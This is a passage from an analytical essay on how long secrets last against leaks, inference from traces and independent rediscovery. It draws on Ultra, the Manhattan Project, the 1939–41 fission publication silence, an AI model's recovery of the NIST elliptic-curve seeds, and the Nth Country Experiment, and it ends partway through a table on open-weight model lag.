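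Well-connected insiders eventually revealed the secrets, and each breach made the next one easier. In 1950 Duff Cooper, a wartime minister, published a novel based on Operation Mincemeat, in which British intelligence planted false plans on a corpse off the coast of Spain. Ewen Montagu, who had run the operation and was under orders to deny all knowledge of it, demanded that the government either prosecute Cooper or let him publish too. The government let Montagu publish, and his book appeared in 1953 without mentioning Ultra. In 1972 J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, described how Britain had controlled German spies. MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) wanted to prosecute him because they feared that the whole system of secrecy would collapse. Winterbotham's book came out two years later.

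This is good evidence against treating leaks as independent. It also shows that p changed over time, because the secret was losing its value. According to Aldrich, one suggested reason for keeping the secret was that some countries still used Enigma machines and Britain and the United States were reading their messages. By the 1970s the machines were wearing out. Officials also wanted good publicity after Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside SIS, had made British intelligence look foolish in his memoirs. Schaefer (2024), in *The Rush to Transparency*, lists three decisions that opened the subject: the 1971 decision to commission an official history, and the 1974 decisions to let Winterbotham publish and to release the decrypted messages. Ultra therefore came out partly because its keepers stopped trying to hide it. The keepers of a technology that stayed dangerous would have less reason to stop.

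### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project relied on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part of a secret that their work needs. Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Because of compartmentalisation, few of the workers in the project's plants knew what they were making.

*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites the Manhattan Project's official history, which records over 1,500 cases of loose talk or leakage after September 1943 and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. For example, Protestant clergymen in the South began preaching about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided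 it was harmless.

The Manhattan Project's worst press leak came in March 1944, when the Cleveland Press published an article by John Raper, who had been on holiday in New Mexico. The article, reprinted in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013), named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of huge explosions. Raper's favourite theory was that Oppenheimer was building a ray to stop aircraft engines. General Groves stopped other publications from following up the story and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wellerstein knows of no sign that Germany or Japan used the article, and thinks the project was lucky.

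Compartmentalisation failed against the Soviet Union. It could not keep the bomb's design from Fuchs, who needed to understand the bomb to do his job at Los Alamos. The people guarding the secret did not know they had lost it. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 page from the official history whose author believed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

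Grimes's model doesn't cover such a case, because it treats exposure as a single event that everybody notices. A successful spy tells one government and nobody else. If the spy is never caught, the secret appears to have been kept. Hagen thinks the data leave out secrets that were successfully kept, but spies may have passed on some of them.

### A leak that people believe

The record of the Manhattan Project contradicts Grimes's assumption that any leak from a conspirator is enough to expose the secret. If some 130,000 people worked on the project for two years, then 1,500 leaks come to about six per thousand people per year, over a thousand times Grimes's lowest p. That p measures only the leaks that expose a secret, so it doesn't imply that there would be no word for gossip, as Robbins claimed in ridiculing it. People gossip far more often than they expose secrets, because hardly any gossip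 reaches someone who understands it, believes it and can act on it.

Hagen's best examples come from the NSA. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information, but few people paid attention until Snowden came forward with documents to prove what he said.

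Enigma has a similar history. *Der Fall Wicher*, a study of what German intelligence knew about attacks on the machine, reports a German officer's claim that Austrian codebreakers could sometimes read Enigma messages before 1938. The news does not seem to have alarmed the Germans. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* notes that a Polish author mentioned the Allied success in print in 1967, and that the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge did so in his 1973 memoirs. Gustave Bertrand, a French general, published a book about it the same year, but Campbell says it attracted little notice. Winterbotham wrote from memory and made mistakes, but his book had a foreword by a former head of the Royal Air Force, and the government did not contradict it.

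A leaked design or method can do harm even if the public thinks the leaker is a crank, because whoever receives it can test it. Soviet physicists did not need to trust Fuchs once they could check his figures. Scandals are different, because an accusation against officials depends on the credibility of the person making it.

### Countermeasures over generations

Compartmentalisation protects a secret mainly by keeping N, the number of people who know it, small, although it also hinders the work. Keeping N small is harder when a secret must last for generations, because people who retire still know it. If each post changes hands every 20 years and its holder lives for another 30 after leaving, there are two and a half living people who know the secret for every post. The model's limit of 125 people for a century would then allow only 50 posts. Those posts must include everyone who directs the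 work as a whole, since somebody has to fit the parts together.

Compartments also don't protect a secret from staff who discover it by accident. According to Hagen, the philosopher M Dentith observed that none of the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for example, had played no part in the misconduct he found in his laboratory. Anyone close enough to notice that something is wrong might therefore leak the secret.

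Vetting can fail to keep out people who would talk, as it did with Fuchs at Los Alamos and Philby at SIS. Those who start a secret programme can choose colleagues who agree with them, but values change over several generations, and they cannot control what later staff will find acceptable. Many of the doctors in the Tuskegee study apparently still thought it justified even after penicillin became available. Peter Buxtun, who joined the Public Health Service later, was appalled by it, complained to his superiors and finally went to the press in 1972.

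Legal penalties deter some leakers, though the Manhattan Project relied more on patriotism and usually just reprimanded and warned offenders. Punishing people also tends to draw attention to what they revealed. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in the 1970s that investigators sometimes dropped cases of leaking and spying because a prosecution would have disclosed still more. According to the Justice Department, as quoted by FAS, the FBI identified suspects in about half of the leak cases it opened between 2005 and 2009, but prosecutions were extremely rare.

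The powerful have even less to fear. Nobody was going to prosecute Churchill's friends, and when MI5 and SIS pressed for action against Masterman, the decision went to a Foreign Secretary he had taught at Oxford, who recalled thinking, "Lock up the best amateur spin bowler in England?" Masterman had also arranged to publish in the United States, where the Official Secrets Act did not apply. The dead cannot be punished at all, and their papers may turn up in an attic or an archive. For some time in the 1980s, scholars could read the files of Sir John Slessor, the air marshal who wrote Winterbotham's foreword, in a museum before the Ministry of Defence noticed and took them away.

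After a leak, the keepers can still attack the leaker. The FBI fired Whitehurst, and it took him ten years to clear his name. Such attacks work best while it is one person's word against an institution's, and they become harder as other people come forward. Even a claim that everyone has dismissed stays in print, where later readers can find it. After 1974, historians went back to the hints in earlier memoirs, and to puzzling references to a "Most Secret Source" in files open since 1972, and finally understood them.

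## How outsiders work out a secret from the traces it leaves

The historians who reread those memoirs after 1974 already knew what to look for. Outsiders can also work out a secret without being told it, because secret work changes things they can observe, such as what scientists publish and what drifts downwind of a test site. Dath ilan's Keepers leave such a trace whenever they bet in a prediction market. On Earth, the best-known example is physicists' attempt to keep nuclear fission out of the journals.

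### The silence about fission

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's thought experiment, did try to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction and wanted the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), the historian Spencer Weart writes that British physicists were cool towards him because they suspected he wanted the patent for money and found scientific secrecy an alien idea. Even those who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries thought secrecy would slow science and corrupt it by interfering with open criticism.

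In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that physicists had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released neutrons that could split more nuclei, and nobody yet knew whether this happened. Frédéric Joliot in Paris was likely to look for these neutrons. Szilard wrote to him suggesting that physicists might have to withhold such results, but Joliot did not reply.

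By March two groups at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, had found the neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold the papers, and Fermi, who wanted to publish, agreed to go along with the majority. Within a day or two they learned that Joliot and two colleagues had published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March, and Fermi decided there was no longer any point in waiting. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose a joint silence anyway. Joliot answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already reported similar work. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Days later the physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

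Szilard's plan needed every laboratory that could do the experiment to agree, and one refusal was enough to defeat it. It also came after the news of fission was out. Badash (1986), a study of how people reacted to fission, found that it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb of terrible power had come closer. At the end of that year, Louis Turner of Princeton reviewed nearly a hundred papers on fission, all from the previous twelve months. He told Szilard he found it hard to see the principle behind keeping the subject secret when newspapers were publicising the separation of uranium isotopes.

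The war changed physicists' minds. In 1940 Turner agreed to hold back a paper on how ordinary uranium might be turned into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement of how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review manuscripts on fission. American journals sent it their submissions, and it asked authors to delay publication if the results seemed dangerous. This voluntary system worked. Gaylord Harnwell, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote after the war that free research in nuclear physics "ceased abruptly in 1941", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts.

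In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without any outside cause. This was a major discovery, but it "passed without comment", according to JF Ptak Science Books. In 1942 Flyorov, now a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's short biography of Flyorov, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and had classified their results. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

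Turner's hundred papers a year come to about eight a month. If papers had kept appearing at random at that rate, the chance of a month without any would have been about one in 3,000. The gap was therefore unlikely to be chance, but the war could also explain it, since many physicists had moved from their usual work into radar. Flyorov's best clue was that nobody had followed up his own paper, although any laboratory interested in fission should have wanted to.

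Flyorov's letter was only part of what influenced Stalin. According to the Wilson Center, which publishes Soviet documents on the bomb, Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after prodding from his own scientists and reports from his spies. Soviet intelligence already knew of the Western work, so the missing papers mostly confirmed what the government had heard. Flyorov's case matters because he inferred that work from the missing papers, without help from spies.

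The silence probably slowed Germany down. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured the neutron absorption of graphite in Heidelberg and got too high a figure, apparently because his sample was impure. The German project came to rely instead on heavy water, which it could get only from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. If Fermi's measurement had been published, German physicists would have known that purer graphite was worth pursuing. It is uncertain how much difference this made, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did point out the impurities, and the army seems to have decided that purifying graphite would cost too much.

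On balance, the American physicists gained more than they lost by withholding their papers. They revealed that somebody was working on a bomb, which Soviet spies had found out anyway, but they kept the graphite measurement and plutonium out of print. They might have revealed even less by starting sooner. Flyorov could notice the gap only because so many papers had come before it, and there would be no such gap in a field that had never published anything.

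### A story, a seminar and some spoiled film

The physicists could not take back what they had published in 1939, and anyone could draw conclusions from it. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill in which one side in a war separates uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and makes a bomb from it. The warring sides are the Sixa and the Seilla, "Axis" and "Allies" spelled backwards. Army counter-intelligence agents questioned the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, who said that he had suggested the idea to Cartmill and that the science came from public sources. They also investigated Cartmill and had his postman sound him out. They found no leak, and the bomb in the story would not have worked.

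The editor later said that he had talked the agents out of banning such stories by arguing that readers would notice if atomic bombs vanished from the magazine. If his account is accurate, he had recognized the problem that Flyorov's letter illustrates. The investigators couldn't tell a good guess from a leak without asking questions, and by asking they revealed to the people they interviewed that the guess was worth investigating.

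Official disclosures give outsiders more to reason from. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the atomic bomb worked. They began with the official Smyth Report and, according to Physics Today, extrapolated into dangerous territory wherever they thought they knew enough to go further. They opposed scientific secrecy and compiled their notes into a book for publication early in 1946. The War Department objected, and the book did not appear until 1948. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* fought a similar dispute in court over an article on the hydrogen bomb.

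Other traces are physical. In late 1945, Eastman Kodak's customers complained of fogged X-ray film. Julian Webb, a Kodak physicist, traced the fogging to radioactive strawboard packaging from an Indiana mill that drew its water from the Wabash River. Kodak had found radium in its packaging before, but this radiation faded much too quickly to be radium, and Webb identified the source as cerium-141, a product of nuclear fission. He concluded that it came from the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, which the Manhattan Project had set off in New Mexico on 16 July. Wind had carried the debris over a thousand miles, and rain had washed it into the river.

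Everyone already knew about the bomb when Webb explained the cerium, which would have been much harder for him to do before Hiroshima. Once people know what such a trace means, a test is very hard to hide. In September 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and scientists worked out from it that the Soviet Union had exploded its first bomb a few days earlier without announcing it.

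### A model of gradual disclosure

Almost none of these traces would have revealed much alone. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what happens when they accumulate.

If fragments of a secret surface at random at an average rate of λ a year, and anyone who has k of them can work out the rest, the average time to exposure is k/λ. If one fragment surfaces every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and ten are enough, the secret lasts 20 years on average. The chance that it comes out within the first five years is only about one in 3,600. A secret with the same average life that a single leak could expose would have a 22 per cent chance of coming out within five years.

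Fragments can also disappear when witnesses die, or when documents go out of print or sit unread in an archive. If a fragment has a chance μ of being lost each year, the number available at once settles at around λ/μ. A secret can last a long time while that number stays well below k, but eventually enough fragments will appear close together in time to reveal it.

The average wait can be worked out one fragment at a time. Let Tₙ be the average time it takes to go from n available fragments to n + 1. Then T₀ = 1/λ, and

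Tₙ = 1/λ + (nμ/λ)Tₙ₋₁,

where the second term covers the time spent replacing fragments that are lost along the way. Adding up T₀ to Tₖ₋₁ gives the average time to exposure.

| New fragments a year | Fragments needed | Average life of a fragment | Average time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | unlimited | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 years | about 130 years |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 years | about 3,300 years |
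| 0.5 | 6 | 10 years | about 23 years |
| 1 | 10 | 10 years | about 19 years |

In the model, a secret survives about 25 times as long if fragments last five years before being forgotten instead of ten. The model favours outsiders by assuming that somebody collects every fragment and recognises what it is, when nobody may be looking for a deep secret. It also treats all fragments as equally useful, although the world learned more from Hiroshima alone than it would have from ten smaller hints.

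### What AI changes

Flyorov was one of very few people who could have drawn his conclusion, because he knew the field, had access to the journals and had a personal reason to wonder why publication had stopped. An AI system can search the literature of every field for authors who have stopped publishing, even without a special reason to look.

Software then changes each number in the model in a way that makes the secret harder to keep. It can find a document that everybody has forgotten, so fragments last longer. It can also pick out details no human reader would have recognised as fragments, so more of them surface. If it can fill gaps by reasoning, outsiders need fewer of them. In the table, cutting the number needed from ten to six shortens the life of the secret from about 130 years to 23, and doubling the rate at which fragments appear has much the same effect.

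Easy searching also produces false alarms. Someone who checks 3,000 subjects for a silent month as unlikely as the one above should expect to find one by chance. An AI system that looks everywhere will therefore find many meaningless patterns, and the hard part becomes checking them. How much AI helps depends heavily on whether a guess can be tested.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model solved a puzzle in which the test was perfect. The puzzle concerned a set of elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000 and that now help to secure much of the web. The main ones have the form

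y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly any value of b should be secure, but in principle someone could engineer a value that made the encryption weak. To prevent this, the designers derived b from a "seed", an arbitrary number that they put through a scrambling function called a hash. Nobody could then choose b directly. But someone who secretly knew how to break a certain class of curves could have tried one seed after another until a curve of that class came up.

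The seeds came from the NSA, which did not explain them. People had reason to be suspicious, since the agency had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but no longer remembered it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The colleague who wrote the code had forgotten the details too. The engineer Steve Weis requested NIST's records, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had none, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

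Solinas died in 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, to be tripled if the winner gave it to charity (Robinson 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*).

Three years later an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to find out how the NSA had made the seeds, without mentioning the joke. The model took less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it guessed that the original program had used one of the ordinary random number generators of the 1990s. Such a generator turns a starting number into a long series of random-looking numbers, and the same starting number always gives the same series. The model wrote a program to compare the seeds with 34 possible combinations of generators, and noticed that certain bits in several seeds were always zero. This pattern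 is typical of a generator called lrand48 and had a one in 5,810 chance of occurring by accident.

The model then had to recover the generator's internal state. For some curves it could do this by trying the possibilities. For the main ones, the seeds preserved less of each output, so it used lattice reduction, a standard mathematical method, to reconstruct the state from the few bits that were left. It then ran the generator backwards and recovered ten starting numbers. All ten corresponded to times between May 1997 and April 1998, because the NSA's program had started the generator from the computer's clock.

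News.at's *P-256 und die NSA* points out that running the generator forwards reproduces all 160 bits of each seed, which rules out coincidence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program. It takes 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tries them as a seed and moves on if the curve is unsuitable. When he started it from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate was the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

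Valsorda's program accepts about twice as many seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. He suggests the original program may have had a bug. The model also failed to explain one seed, for a curve called B-163, and the starting points that four of the main curves use for their calculations.

These gaps do not leave room for the backdoor that people had feared. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique that would have needed a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Even if the NSA could have started at any of those seconds and picked from the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, which Valsorda considers far too few.

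No new information had come out before the secret was worked out. The seeds had been public for 26 years, and the generator and lattice reduction are even older. Nobody had put them together, and the only witness had sent people in the wrong direction. Weis, who had investigated the joke story for years, was on the Anthropic team that claimed the bounty.

But this fact had been lost, and there is no sign that anyone was guarding it. The NSA had not tried to disguise the generator. Cook notes that the search took a lot of brute force, with some cleverness in deciding what to try. The result is good evidence that AI can use traces in public data to recover what people have forgotten, if there is an exact way to check the answer. It is weaker evidence that AI can uncover secrets that people actively protect.

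### Hiding the traces

People keeping a secret can offer an innocent explanation for what outsiders see. The Manhattan Project called its reactor physicists in Chicago the Metallurgical Laboratory, and after the Trinity test the Army told local newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. This explained the flash and the noise but would not have explained cerium in an Indiana mill, because a cover story can only deal with the traces its inventors thought of. Cover can also take considerable resources. To protect Ultra, British commanders sent reconnaissance aircraft to be seen over enemy convoys whose routes they already knew, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had led to the attack that followed.

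The American physicists could have made their silence less obvious by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission. Flyorov would then have found familiar names in the journals. But writing good papers takes time from the people the secret project needs, and bad papers would attract attention. A careful reader might also notice that a whole field had moved all at once from important questions to dull ones. AI could now write many of the papers, but the scientists named on them would still have to answer questions about them at conferences.

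Decoys work by mixing false traces with the true ones. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used fake radio traffic and double agents to invent an army group that was supposedly about to invade near Calais, and German commanders kept troops there for weeks after the real invasion. That decoy had to last only a few months, whereas one that protects a technology for generations has to stay consistent with everything else outsiders learn in that time.

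AI makes decoys less useful when there is a quick test for the right answer, as there was for the seeds. Suppose an outsider has ten true fragments and ten false ones, and does not know which are which. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten from the twenty, far too many for a person to work through, but a computer can test them all. Without a quick test, the decoys still work, and AI can help the keepers invent more of them.

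People keeping a secret can use AI to search for their own traces before anyone else does. This helps most with unreleased material, because they cannot recall every copy of a published journal or standard. Removing papers from the libraries they can reach leaves another gap for someone like Flyorov to notice.

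## How others discover the same thing independently

Even if a society silenced every insider and removed every trace of a discovery, someone else could make the same discovery independently. How long the secret lasts depends on how many other people are searching and how likely they are to succeed.

### How common simultaneous discovery is

Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter calls such cases of independent invention common in an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the knowledge it needs is in place, whoever the inventor is.

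The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because others working on them gave up when they saw the result in print. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the discoveries people would have made had they not read about them first.

A simpler weakness of the lists is that they leave out everything only one person discovered. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects studies that count both single and repeated discoveries. In a 1966 survey of about 1,900 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where teams deposit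 their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, more than one team had worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. At the US patent office, only about 0.02 per cent of applications were involved in formal disputes over who had invented something first.

Clancy then considers a discoverer who drops an idea without publishing it. If the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance of publication is 10 per cent a year, the chance of an idea remaining unpublished for 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

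Scientists who are cut off from each other also tend to work on increasingly different subjects instead of making the same discoveries. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research subjects diverged further each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

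Clancy concludes that if knowledge were lost, people would rediscover the main ideas but not many of their offshoots. The ideas most easily lost are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people look for them. This makes dath ilan's silence about AGI more sensible than it first appears, since people who have never heard that a technology matters are less likely to search for it. By the same reasoning, a technology that the rest of the world already wants is harder to hide.

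### Two secrets that cryptographers found again

Secret discoveries test Merton's idea better than published ones, because outsiders who do not know about a discovery have no reason to stop searching for it. Cryptography has some of the best-documented cases.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key needed to read it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought this was obviously impossible until he read a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract the noise, which only the receiver knew. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering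 in bed one night whether the same could be done with ordinary encryption, and proving within minutes that it could.

Ellis's number theory was too weak to make the idea practical, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product N. The sender turns a message M into the coded text

C = Mᴺ (mod N),

which means the remainder when Mᴺ is divided by N. Reversing this requires P and Q, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from N. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published the method now called RSA, which raises M to a power e that the recipient can choose. Cocks's version is the special case in which e equals N. The outsiders had therefore found almost the same method as well as the same general idea.

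The second secret is a way of breaking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. If a and b are matching pieces of the two messages and k is the piece of the secret key that the cipher mixes into both, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ marks the positions at which two strings of bits differ. The key drops out, so the attacker can predict how the difference will probably pass through the cipher, and eventually work back to the key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that his team at IBM had known this by 1974 and had designed DES, the American standard cipher, to resist it. IBM published the cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, kept quiet about the reasons for its design, because they would have given the attack away. Many people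 suspected that the silence was hiding a weakness.

| Discovery | Secret record | Open publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | about 16 years |

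The three-month delay is misleadingly short, because Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ wrote up his method for agreeing on a key long after he thought of it. Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis were already in print in 1988. Its independent discovery probably took so long partly because few academics studied how to break ciphers in the 1970s, whereas businesses could see an obvious use for public keys. The published DES cipher also gave outsiders a clue, and some of them worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying it.

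These delays are also the longest lead the secret-keepers could have had, and their actual lead may have been shorter. The point of hiding differential cryptanalysis was to preserve an American advantage over other countries. If a foreign intelligence agency had found the technique in 1980, that agency would have kept it secret too, and the public record would look the same.

GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, according to the US government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By then the method had been public for 20 years, and open researchers had taken it further than GCHQ had. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He says they did not think of using the method to manage keys either, but this seems wrong, since Ellis began with the armed forces' trouble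 in handling vast numbers of keys.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested rediscovery directly by asking two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn later left. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of it.

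The three could use the laboratory's computers and its library of unclassified reports, but no classified information. They had to communicate with the committee overseeing them in writing, because the members' facial expressions might have revealed whether their approach was right. Under the "born secret" rule, they needed security clearances to work on their own ideas.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort, and produced a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. Experts at the laboratory judged that a bomb built from it would have exploded with a force similar to the Hiroshima bomb. The team could have finished much sooner with a simpler weapon, but found the harder one more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

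James Frank, who edited the experiment's report, said the participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, so the result does not mean that any three physicists could do the same. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of later research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. A country that wanted a bomb could presumably find three such people, but it would still need the plutonium. According to the report, the plants to produce it would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff.

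### Whether skill can be lost

The experiment seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if everyone with practical experience of designing them died. If three beginners can design a bomb using a library, those deaths may not erase much of the knowledge needed to design one.

But nobody built the Livermore design, and other programmes had trouble with the building, including Livermore's own. Dennis recounts that the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enriched uranium from China in 1982, but they hardly seem to have sped up its programme. According to Dennis, the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a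 good weapons designer. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that even their enormous computer simulations did not replace human judgement.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Livermore's first designs failed partly because the laboratory was deliberately trying something new. South Africa built a bomb with a relatively small programme that took some short cuts. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that building nuclear weapons again would be partly like inventing them. Dennis expects a shortage of skill to slow a programme and make it more expensive, but not stop it. The Livermore experiment is consistent with both claims, because it tested whether people could recover the written knowledge, not the practical knowledge.

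Manufacturers turn skills into products, which is a more serious problem for anyone relying on lost skills. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to use it. A technology that consists entirely of text offers even less protection. Once Cocks's method was public, a programmer could use it without meeting him.

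### How much time secrecy buys

A simple formula gives the time that a perfectly kept secret lasts. Suppose that n outside groups are searching, and that each succeeds at the same yearly rate r, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has succeeded after t years is exp(−nrt), and the average lead is

1/(nr).

If twenty groups each succeed at a rate of 2 per cent a year, the average lead is 1/(20 × 0.02) = 2.5 years. With two groups the average is 25 years, but there is still an 18 per cent chance of losing the lead within five. Clancy's percentages already cover everyone who is searching, so they are estimates of the product nr. They imply an average lead of about 40 years for an ordinary idea, at 2.5 per cent, and ten years for an important one.

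Leaks shorten the lead. If N insiders each give the secret away at a yearly rate p, as in Grimes's model, the average time until somebody either leaks or rediscovers it is

1/(nr + pN).

At Grimes's lowest p, 10,000 insiders add about 0.04 to the yearly rate. With 20 outside groups, the secret then lasts 2.3 years on average. Stopping every leak would extend this only to 2.5 years, but halving the number of groups would extend it to just over four. When many groups are searching, slowing the search therefore protects the secret more than preventing leaks does. With only two groups, leaks and rediscovery are about equally likely, so preventing leaks helps as much as stopping the search.

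The formula assumes that r stays constant, but better tools and new results in neighbouring fields usually make a discovery easier. With two groups each at 2 per cent a year, the secret has an even chance of lasting about 17 years. If r doubles every five years, that falls to about nine years. The rate is also hard to estimate from history. A single delay of three years and four months, like the one for Cocks's method, is compatible with a true average delay of anywhere from about one year to more than a century.

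A society trying to hide a technology would do well to restrict the resources needed to rediscover it, as dath ilan does with computing. Advanced chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so a government can count them and limit who gets them, which it cannot do with ideas. With fewer chips, fewer groups could search for AGI, and each would progress more slowly. The shortage would also hold back anyone who had already learned the method from a leak. Fissile material is a similar bottleneck for nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive still considers access to it the most significant barrier to their spread, almost 60 years after the Livermore team finished its design. But unlike plutonium, chips have so many harmless uses that restricting them would burden nearly everyone.

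### Rediscovery among AI developers

AI can raise r in many fields at once. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem in computer science, and OpenAI then released one too, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies' models had probably become good enough to solve it only recently, since two proofs would be very unlikely to arrive almost together if the chance of solving it had been the same every year. The release dates don't show when each company found its proof, because one may have held a finished proof until the other published. But in that case, keeping the first proof secret would have gained very little time.

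AI models themselves are also hard to keep ahead of the competition. Some developers publish open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter it. Several organisations have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI has measured the gap in overall ability and, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has made its own estimate for cybersecurity, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated an overall figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

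| Date | Source | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | overall | 3 months |
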